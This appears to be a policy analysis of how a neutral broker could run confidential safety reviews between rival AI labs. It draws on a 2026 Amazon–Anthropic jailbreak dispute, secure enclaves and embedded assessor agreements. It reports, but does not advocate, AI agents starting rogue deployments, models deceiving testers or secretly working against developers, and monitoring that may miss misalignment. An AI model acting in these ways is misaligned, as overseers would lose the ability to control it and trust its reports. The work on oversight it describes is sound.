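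Outside experts mostly criticised the order. Moussouris, who has advised the US government on export controls, thought officials had misread the research. In Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story, the technology policy researcher Jimmy Goodrich called the order "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Anthropic's British and Canadian staff from doing research. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune the order was on "very shaky legal ground". These experts mostly criticised the government's remedy, which could be too broad even if the flaw behind it is real.

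The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. Government testers at CAISI examined the safeguards before the order was lifted. Moussouris had warned that nobody could block this use of the model without making it worse at defensive work, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter interrupts harmless programming more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, but the government does not appear to have published a judgement on how serious the original flaw was.

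### Amazon's interests and the Forum's channel

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, used an earlier version of Mythos to look for flaws in its own software, and competed with Anthropic in developing AI models.

These interests conflict. As an investor, Amazon stood to lose money if the government shut down Anthropic's best product, so it seems unlikely that Amazon was simply trying to damage a competitor. As a cloud provider, it had good reason to worry about cyberattacks, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. None of this establishes Amazon's motive, but a company in its position would have trouble convincing everyone that it was a neutral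 judge of Anthropic's safeguards, whatever it found.

Amazon and Anthropic are also members of the Forum, whose sharing agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks. No published account of the dispute appears to describe Amazon using the Forum's channel, and Anthropic did not mention the Forum when it explained the episode on 30 June. Amazon could still have used the channel privately. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon notified Anthropic but not how it did so.

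Using the channel might have warned the other member firms sooner, but it probably would not have resolved the argument over severity. The public summaries of the agreement also include no requirement that a member wait for the affected lab before speaking to a government.

### Why one case stayed friendly

| | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Amazon and Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Both labs agreed to the tests | No agreed terms reported |
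| Model | Public models, some close to replacement | A public model, days after its release |
| Safeguards | Each lab relaxed some of its own | Amazon tried to get past them |
| Results | Both labs published | Amazon's report went to officials and Anthropic |
| Who judged the findings | Each lab judged the other's models | The US government |
| Consequence | Neither lab had to do anything | 19 days without Fable 5 |

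The 2025 exercise also had no referee, but it hardly needed one. The models were already on sale, the labs were looking for general tendencies, and neither had to withdraw a product because of what the other found. OpenAI could voluntarily correct its grader's mistakes, and Anthropic could publish results that made o3 look better than Claude, without much harm to either company. They might have been less cooperative if a finding had threatened a new release.

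In 2026 the government decided whether Fable could stay on the market. Amazon and Anthropic had not agreed on who would repeat the test or how long Anthropic would have to respond. The government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier that year after the two disagreed over military uses of Claude. Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order, but Anthropic still had reason to doubt that it was getting a neutral hearing.

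The order may also make labs less willing to look for problems together. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, warned that developers might become less open with the government about possible flaws, Ma reports. They could become warier of each other for the same reason. A lab that lets a competitor test its next model now has to consider that a disputed finding could reach officials within two days of launch and lead to the product's removal from the market the day after.

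## How a broker can receive and guard material from rival labs

After the Fable 5 dispute, a lab deciding whether to open its work to a rival will want to know who will hold the material. A single leak between competitors would probably end the arrangement, so a broker should receive only the material the review needs.

### What a reviewer may need

How much the broker has to receive depends on the claim under review. To confirm that a particular training method caused an improvement, a reviewer may need nearly everything in the table below, which lists items from least to most revealing. The order is a judgement that draws on Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) and on the risks that Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert mapped for the British defence think tank RUSI, with Google's support, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026).

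| Item | What a reviewer can check | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a public model | How the model treats customers | Very little, since any customer can get them |
| Private test sets | Whether the tests measure the right thing | Train a model to pass them |
| Log of decisions during training | How the lab reacted to warning signs | Learn which problems came up and roughly how the lab fixed them |
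| Transcripts with the model's full reasoning | Whether graders missed something | Train its own model on them, given enough |
| Training data and research code | Whether anything else changed between two versions | Copy expensive work |
| Algorithms and model design | Whether the result has another explanation | Adopt an idea after reading a few sentences |
| Model weights | How the model behaves with and without the method | Run the whole product |

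Apollo distinguishes "diffuse" secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from "concentrated" ones, which fit into a few sentences. Transcripts are diffuse because nobody can train a competitive model on fifty of them, so a broker can protect them by limiting how much anyone copies out. An algorithm is concentrated, and a reviewer can remember it whatever computer controls are in place, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

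Weights are the worst thing to lose, but they are in one respect easier to guard than an algorithm, because a machine can run them without anyone looking at them, while a reviewer has to understand an algorithm to judge it.

Material can also leak without espionage. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues treat this as accidental exposure, and they also warn about stolen passwords and access that stays open after a review ends. A broker holding six labs' secrets would be a more attractive target than any of the researchers Meta approved.

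### One intermediary for several labs

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers stop certain work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. The joint pause would carry the greatest antitrust risk, but labs could use a shared auditor without agreeing to pause.

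Apollo makes a different argument for sharing. Detecting scheming takes specialised skills that labs do not compete on, so an outside group can develop those skills once and use them at several labs. This works only if assessments for scheming become normal practice. Apollo intends to carry them out itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the economic point seems right. The Frontier Model Forum observed in 2025 that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, so six labs looking for reviewers would probably hire the same ones.

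METR has already held confidential material from several rival labs at once. For a 2026 risk report, it used internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), adds that the work included a private report for each company. Neither account suggests that METR ran one lab's secret tests on another lab's model, which would be harder.

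Apollo also points to chip factories, which handle designs from competing clients. They are a good precedent for keeping one client's secrets from another, but a chip factory does not have to tell one client whether another client's design works.

### How US aviation does it

US aviation has used intermediaries for about fifty years. Flight Safety Foundation's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Safety Data Through Trust and Collaboration* describes an airliner crash near Washington in 1974. Investigators found that another flight had met the same problem on the same approach only weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the crew of the plane that crashed.

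The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) followed in 1976. Pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The FAA brought in NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

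ASRS relies on individuals. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA and industry launched in 2007, collects data from whole companies and is therefore closer to what a broker for AI labs would do. The FAA pays for it, but MITRE, a non-profit that runs federal research centres, holds the data. This includes digital flight recordings and safety reports from crews and maintenance staff, according to ASIAS. Three rules encourage companies to take part:

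- **Consent.** Operators choose whether to join, and governance agreements cover the data they supply.
- **De-identification.** MITRE strips out anything that would identify the operator, then combines the data with everyone else's.
- **No punishment.** NBAA (2017), the trade association for business aviation, describes confidentiality and non-punitive reporting as foundational values of the programme.

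In return, participants see the pooled findings. Since 2010, airlines have also been able to compare their safety records with an anonymous industry norm. An airline with twice the usual number of terrain warnings can see that it has a problem without learning which competitors do better.

ASIAS had 45 member airlines and 15 business operators in August 2015, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. About three years later, Mark's *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing* reported 47 airlines, 88 business operators and 12 universities. Most airlines had joined by then, and most of the growth came from smaller operators.

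The programme's first study, completed in 2008, examined cockpit warnings that an aircraft was too close to the ground. According to ASIAS's *About* page, the study led a joint government and industry safety team to adopt three measures against crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into terrain.

ASIAS clearly helped the industry find hazards, but how many lives it saved is harder to say, because most of the improvement in safety came before it began. MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* repeats the view that ASIAS dramatically improved the safety of US commercial flying, but the same safety team had already reported an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate in 2007, the year ASIAS began.

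### Why removing names hides little among six labs

Anonymity works much less well in a small group. A lab that receives an unsigned finding can rule itself out, which leaves five possible sources among the Forum's members. If the finding mentions a feature found in only two of those labs' models, two possible sources remain. In a group of 45 airlines, a clue that fitted two-fifths of the other members would leave about 18. Transcripts are especially revealing because regular users can often recognise a model by its style.

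Averages can also reveal a single lab's result when the group changes. Suppose that five labs' models mislead testers in 8% of trials on average, and that the average rises to 9% when a sixth lab joins and the other labs' figures stay the same. Anyone can work out that the sixth lab's figure is 14%. A broker could publish broad ranges instead, but these would be less useful to a lab trying to judge its own model.

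MITRE has supported a smaller pool in the Asia-Pacific region, with four nations and 12 aviation organisations, which is still twice as many organisations as the Forum has members.

Pooling also would not help lab B find out whether one method from one lab works, because it would produce an average across six labs. Pooled data from thousands of flights is useful to airlines because they want to know where a familiar hazard occurs and how often.

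Labs can more easily copy the separation between the organisation that holds the data and the one that can punish. The FAA regulates pilots and airlines, but pilots send their reports to NASA and airlines send their recordings to MITRE. A lab would likewise be more open with a broker that could not take its model off the market.

### Separate review teams

Without anonymity, a broker has to control who sees the material itself. The simplest way is to choose people who cannot use it. Companies negotiating a merger often appoint a "clean team", a few employees or outside advisers who may read the other side's confidential prices and contracts. The team gives its company's managers only a summary, and its members take no part in related commercial decisions for an agreed period.

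Lab B could do the same by letting three researchers study lab A's method and barring them from product work for a year. This would take people away from training lab B's models, since those who train models are usually the best able to judge a training method. The bar would also be hard to enforce, because lab A could check which projects the three worked on but not what they told colleagues. No leading lab appears to have published rules for such a team.

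A broker could employ reviewers who work for neither lab, and forbid them to join one for some time afterwards. It would still need different people to read lab A's training records and to explain the results to lab B, because someone who had read the records could reveal lab A's method with a careless answer.

### Secure rooms

A secure room limits what reviewers can take away. They read on computers with no internet connection, leave their phones outside, and keep only notes that someone has checked. This suits secrets spread across many documents or records, such as transcripts and training data. In 2026, after a hacking incident, METR's reviewers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, reconstructing messages between AI agents from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

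Holding the review at one lab protects only that lab's material. If lab A hosted the review, lab B's private tests would have to run on lab A's computers, where lab A could copy them. Moving the review to the broker's building would solve that problem, but lab A would then have to send its weights off-site.

Apollo suggests a way to inspect training data without showing it to anyone outside the lab. The reviewer writes instructions for an automated grader, the lab runs the grader over its data, and the reviewer receives only the scores. However, the lab learns what the reviewer is looking for, and the reviewer has to trust the lab to run the check honestly. Apollo also expects that reviewers would need to see some raw data to write good instructions.

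### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave lets a test run without either side seeing the other's material, which rooms do not allow. It is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside. Each lab compares this with the fingerprint of the program it agreed to, and sends its material only if the two match.

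*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire checks that the enclave is running that program, then enters their balance.

An AI test is more complicated because the programs can be secret too. A lab's code for running its model may contain valuable tricks, and a tester may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The whole test works as follows:

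1. The model's owner and the tester agree on the test, and one of them starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special power.
2. Both check the fingerprint.
3. The owner uploads its model and the tester uploads its questions, each with the code needed to use them.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen.

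The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in summer 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI tests. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

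*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. Google could not see the model's answers either, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. According to MINT Research, AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score.

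The trial fell short of the design in ways that would matter more between rival labs. Some of Google's code was too hard to rebuild from public components, so AVERI could not confirm that all of the code was harmless and accepted the risk. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud computer and ran the service that verified the fingerprint. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all Forum members and large cloud providers, so a broker reviewing their models would have to choose carefully whose computers to use.

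### What enclaves cost

Enclaves used to be very slow for this work. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues tested a small Llama 3.1 model in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI. Generating 100,000 tokens, or fragments of text, cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, so a review done this way would not quite test the real product. The compressed model scored 51% on a knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version.

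Enclaves with GPUs add much less overhead. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, with a model of about 744 billion parameters on eight GPUs. The enclave slowed ordinary use by about 7%. It slowed the work by about 33% when the testers also recorded the model's internal activity, because the recording tool made the computer send many more separate instructions over an encrypted connection. The article comes from Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service used in the trial, but a slowdown of this size would not stop a serious review.

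Human work takes much more of the time than computation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, timed a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's safety institute. Preparing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Everyone was on the same call, and the material standing in for secrets was GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a biology dataset. With real secrets in 2026, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck. A permanent broker could save some of this effort by agreeing on standard contracts and software once instead of for each test.

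### What an enclave cannot guarantee

Both labs still have to trust the company that made the chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' enclaves, so that people can choose which result to believe. But this gives thieves more chances to steal the model or the questions, since breaking one enclave is enough to expose them. The largest models will also need many machines, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between machines could reveal how a model is built.

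Results can leak secrets too. If lab B received every answer to its tests, it could use them for adversarial distillation. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a controlled exit that limits what leaves the enclave, along with a standard way to inspect a model without revealing its raw weights. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides.

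The fingerprint shows which files the enclave used, but not where they came from. Lab A could deposit a "before" model that it had deliberately made worse, which would make the new method look better than it is. Only someone who examined the training records could catch this.

Labs that use an enclave therefore still need a broker. Two labs could run an enclave between themselves without handing over their weights or questions, but somebody would still have to read the answers, grade them and check the records.

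### What labs A and B hand over

In the invented review of lab A's method for reducing deception, the broker can match each item to the protection it needs:

| Material | Owner | Location | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the model, with and without the method | Lab A | Enclave | Nobody |
| Training records and data | Lab A | Secure room | Two of the broker's reviewers |
| Transcripts of the original 200 trials | Lab A | Secure room | The same two reviewers |
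| Private deception tests and grading rules | Lab B | Enclave | The broker's graders |

Lab A does not need to deposit everything it used to build the model. Apollo recommends starting with two versions from nearby points in training and sharing only the data that separates them, which here means whatever lab A used after the two versions split. The reviewers can then check whether the method was the only difference between them, without learning how lab A trained the model before the split.

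The enclave runs lab B's tests on both versions and releases the questions and answers to the graders, who have not seen lab A's training records. As before, the graders count 12 lies per 100 answers without the method and 10 with it.

Both labs receive those two numbers. Lab B also learns whether the reviewers found any other difference between the versions, but it does not receive the training data or the model's answers. Lab A does not receive lab B's questions.

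The broker then has to decide how long to keep the answers. Keeping them longer gives a thief more time to steal them, but deleting them immediately would prevent regrading if lab A complains that the graders counted honest mistakes as lies. The broker could encrypt the answers so that opening them requires a key from each lab, and destroy them after 90 days unless a lab has challenged the result.

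## How a broker sets the terms of access, scope and publication

Once a broker can keep both labs' material safe, it has to set the terms of the review. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed similar terms with embedded assessors (outside evaluators whose staff work inside a lab). A broker could copy a lot from these agreements, but each covers only one lab, and a review between rivals needs several more rules.

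### What the assessors may see

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a six-person METR team could use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team. Anthropic compared the team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

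A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a different job for each. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests work. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training.

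The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models with their full reasoning, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
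| Payment | None for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None, though OpenAI pays for computing and supplies equipment |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results about internal-only models |

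Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A broker should adopt the same rule, because readers learn what the reviewers could not examine and the lab gives up no secrets.

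Critics had expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

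Conversations matter because reviewers find in documents only what they think to look for. In the invented review of lab A's training method, an engineer might mention that the team also changed the model's instructions in the same week. Lab A's records might include that change without any sign that it was important.

The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release misses dangers that arise while the lab is still developing and using it internally. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it traces the attack to a much earlier stage of development. Apollo sells embedded assessments, so it benefits from this argument, but it is hard to see how a test of the final product could catch something that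 happened months earlier.

### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo may not publish what it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

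This condition stops an assessor from presenting one employee's mistake as a fact about the company. It also gives OpenAI some control over true remarks it would rather keep private. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles for assessors that it released in September include time to fix a problem before the public hears about it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay clearly makes sense for a working jailbreak, but less so for a finding that a training method does not work, because that finding is of little use to an attacker.

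METR has already published findings under its newer terms with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, and METR released its findings a week later. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

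Readers could not see most of the basis for that estimate. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not supply the missing text. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

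That explanation is reasonable, but such redactions cause a serious problem for cross-lab safety review. Lab A wants to withhold its evidence from "other AI developers", but lab B is one of them and is also the reader that most needs that evidence. If a broker adopted Anthropic's redaction rule unchanged, lab B might learn no more than the public does.

The broker should see the unredacted text, because careful wording can give a false impression without containing a false statement. In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version was just below double, and Anthropic called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

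After reading that version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Someone who read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect that the models had crossed it.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

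In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic had failed to prove it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older and weaker terms. They had only the internal version of Anthropic's August report, without the wider access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, although METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

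Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. It then argues that the company's tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, but it based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

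An invented example shows why that last doubt is so damaging. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, and its test passes 95% of safe models. If the test also passes 80% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 9%. If it passes just 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. The lab sees the same result in both cases, so a reviewer has to find out how often the test would miss a dangerous model.

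The private version of Anthropic's report also contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this without describing the examples. If lab B were deciding whether to copy lab A's monitoring, a one-sentence conclusion like this might be more useful than many pages of partly redacted text.

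METR's agreement may not last, because an argument from limited abilities weakens as the models improve. A broker's report should therefore state which models it covers and what would make its conclusion outdated.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in its May review of Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR criticised the size and framing of Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the claim because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

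Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to METR's review, and METR wrote an updated review. METR kept the original review online and advised people to read that version, since it assessed the report as METR had first received it. The original version of a cross-lab review also needs to stay available. Otherwise lab A could submit weak evidence, fix it after seeing the criticism and leave lab B thinking the evidence had been good all along.

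### Grades of assurance

METR's October reviewers read one document, while its November team spent weeks inside the company. A lab could call either an independent review, so readers need a way to tell them apart, such as the four AI Assurance Levels from Brundage and colleagues. Roughly, an auditor at a higher level takes less on trust.

Nobody appears to have officially graded the current agreements on this scale, so these placements are rough. The October review was probably at or below the lowest level. Transluce's six-week pilot would also be near the bottom, because OpenAI chooses the tests and transcripts that Transluce sees. METR's work inside Anthropic could earn a higher grade if it becomes continuous. The top level should withstand deliberate deception, and METR's work would still fall short of it because METR relies heavily on company data and interviews, which a dishonest company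 could falsify.

A broker should print the grade on the first page of its report. This would keep lab A from advertising a two-week document review as proof that its method works, and let lab B decide whether the grade is high enough for its planned use. Lab B might accept a light review before trying the method on a small experimental model, but want a much deeper one before using it on its main product.

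### One review across four labs

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR used private material from four rival labs in a single review on common terms. The pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them very hard to stop.

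Each company followed the same steps:

1. It gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for that company.
3. The company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a single public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on the draft but had no right to approve it.

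The process shows that four rivals will accept the same terms from one evaluator. But no company tested another's models or checked its research, and METR deliberately avoided drawing attention to comparisons between the companies. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with them affected its judgement. It needed fairly strong reasons to challenge a redaction, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant.

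METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. This may have been necessary to get four companies to join a first attempt, but it would make the published results of a series of cross-lab reviews misleading. If ten labs each submitted a training method, four of the methods failed, and those four labs withdrew, the public would see only six reviews, all successful.

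METR has since argued that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than reviews of single models at release. Lab B needs a review of only one method, but regular company-wide reviews could still help, because a broker that already knew lab A's systems would need less time to check the next claim.

### What a second lab adds to the terms

**Equal access** is the most basic thing a broker could add. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but under different terms. If it found ten problems at Anthropic and four at OpenAI, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had more problems or had let METR see more. A broker that compared the labs by those counts would punish the more open one and encourage both to show less next time.

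A common minimum would prevent this. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks labs to give assessors the same access as their senior risk staff, with exceptions for sensitive customer data. This access includes private conversations with employees. Both labs could sign one access list based on these conditions.

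Equal treatment is harder to define when only lab A's work is under review, because lab A has to open its training records while lab B contributes tests. The fairest rule is probably for the broker to examine both labs' contributions with equal suspicion. If it checks lab A's records for hidden changes, it should also check whether lab B wrote questions that would make any rival's model look bad.

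The same tests should then run on both versions of lab A's model, with the same settings. In 2025 each lab chose its own tests, and the results were hard to compare. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

Using both labs' tests would be better than choosing one set. After the 2025 exercise, Anthropic said in a remark quoted by VentureBeat that no single team could explore all the useful ways to design such tests. The broker should report the two results separately, because an average could hide that a method works on lab A's questions but fails on lab B's.

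The labs should also set the number of trials beforehand. If the broker ran 100 trials on each version and the number of lies fell from 12 to 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. The broker would need about 3,800 trials on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 12% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

**Simultaneous release** prevents either lab from using the result before the other has seen it. If lab A learned on Monday that its method had passed and lab B learned on Friday, lab A could advertise the result for four days before anyone could respond. If either lab gets a delay, it should apply to both. The broker should make one exception and tell any affected lab at once about a flaw that puts people in immediate danger. The terms should not tie a product's release to the report's release, since the labs would then risk breaking antitrust law.

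**What lab B sees** is the most difficult term to negotiate, and there are four main options:

| Lab B receives | Benefit to lab B | Cost to lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Only a verdict | It knows whether the method worked | Very small |
| A verdict, counts and reasons | It can judge how far to rely on the verdict | Small, if the broker words the reasons carefully |
| A description of the method as well | It can try the method itself | Lab A gives away an advantage |
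| The underlying records | It can check the broker's work | Lab A may reveal how it trains its models |

A bare verdict is safe but not very useful, because lab B would learn only that a method it cannot use works on a model it doesn't own. Full records would be useful, but lab A would almost certainly refuse to share them. The middle options are more realistic. For example, lab A could promise in advance to describe its method if the broker confirms that it works, and lab B could agree to use the description only for safety.

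Both labs also have to trust the broker's staff. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard for independent assessments called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its terms at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, writes that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

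The second gap would disqualify a broker, because a company under lab B's control could not be neutral about lab A. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is stricter and rules out evaluators that a leading AI company owns or governs. The problem might also arise less directly, as with Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests independence, but a rival of OpenAI would still want to know whether OpenAI might try again.

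Bak-Coleman also points out that no employment rule can stop an evaluator from hoping for another invitation, and METR's account of its pilot supports this. A broker with many clients would face less of this pressure. If six labs each provided a sixth of its income, it could survive losing one, whereas an evaluator with a single large client might not survive losing that client.

METR and Transluce avoided one conflict of interest by refusing payment, but donors may not want to fund routine checks for some of the world's richest companies. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of letting an audited company pay, and alternatives to it. In a two-lab review, the obvious compromise is for each lab to pay half before the work begins, so that neither can withhold money because it dislikes the result.

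### When AI systems did the research

The terms need further changes if AI systems developed lab A's method with little human help. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, though it was very unsure of the figure. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. As AI takes on more of the research, labs will probably produce more results than human reviewers can check.

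Volume also makes false discoveries more likely. Suppose an AI system tries twenty versions of a training method, none of which works, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance that at least one appears to work is about 64%. If lab A sends the broker only a version that appeared to work, the evidence will look much stronger than it is. The terms should therefore require a log of every version the system tried.

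Because a log can't replace repeating the work, the broker could train a new pair of models, one with the method and one without, and test them on questions the AI system had never seen. Training is expensive, so the labs should agree on a computing budget at the start. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs, but a lab that controls the budget during a review can limit how many unfavorable results the reviewers try to reproduce.

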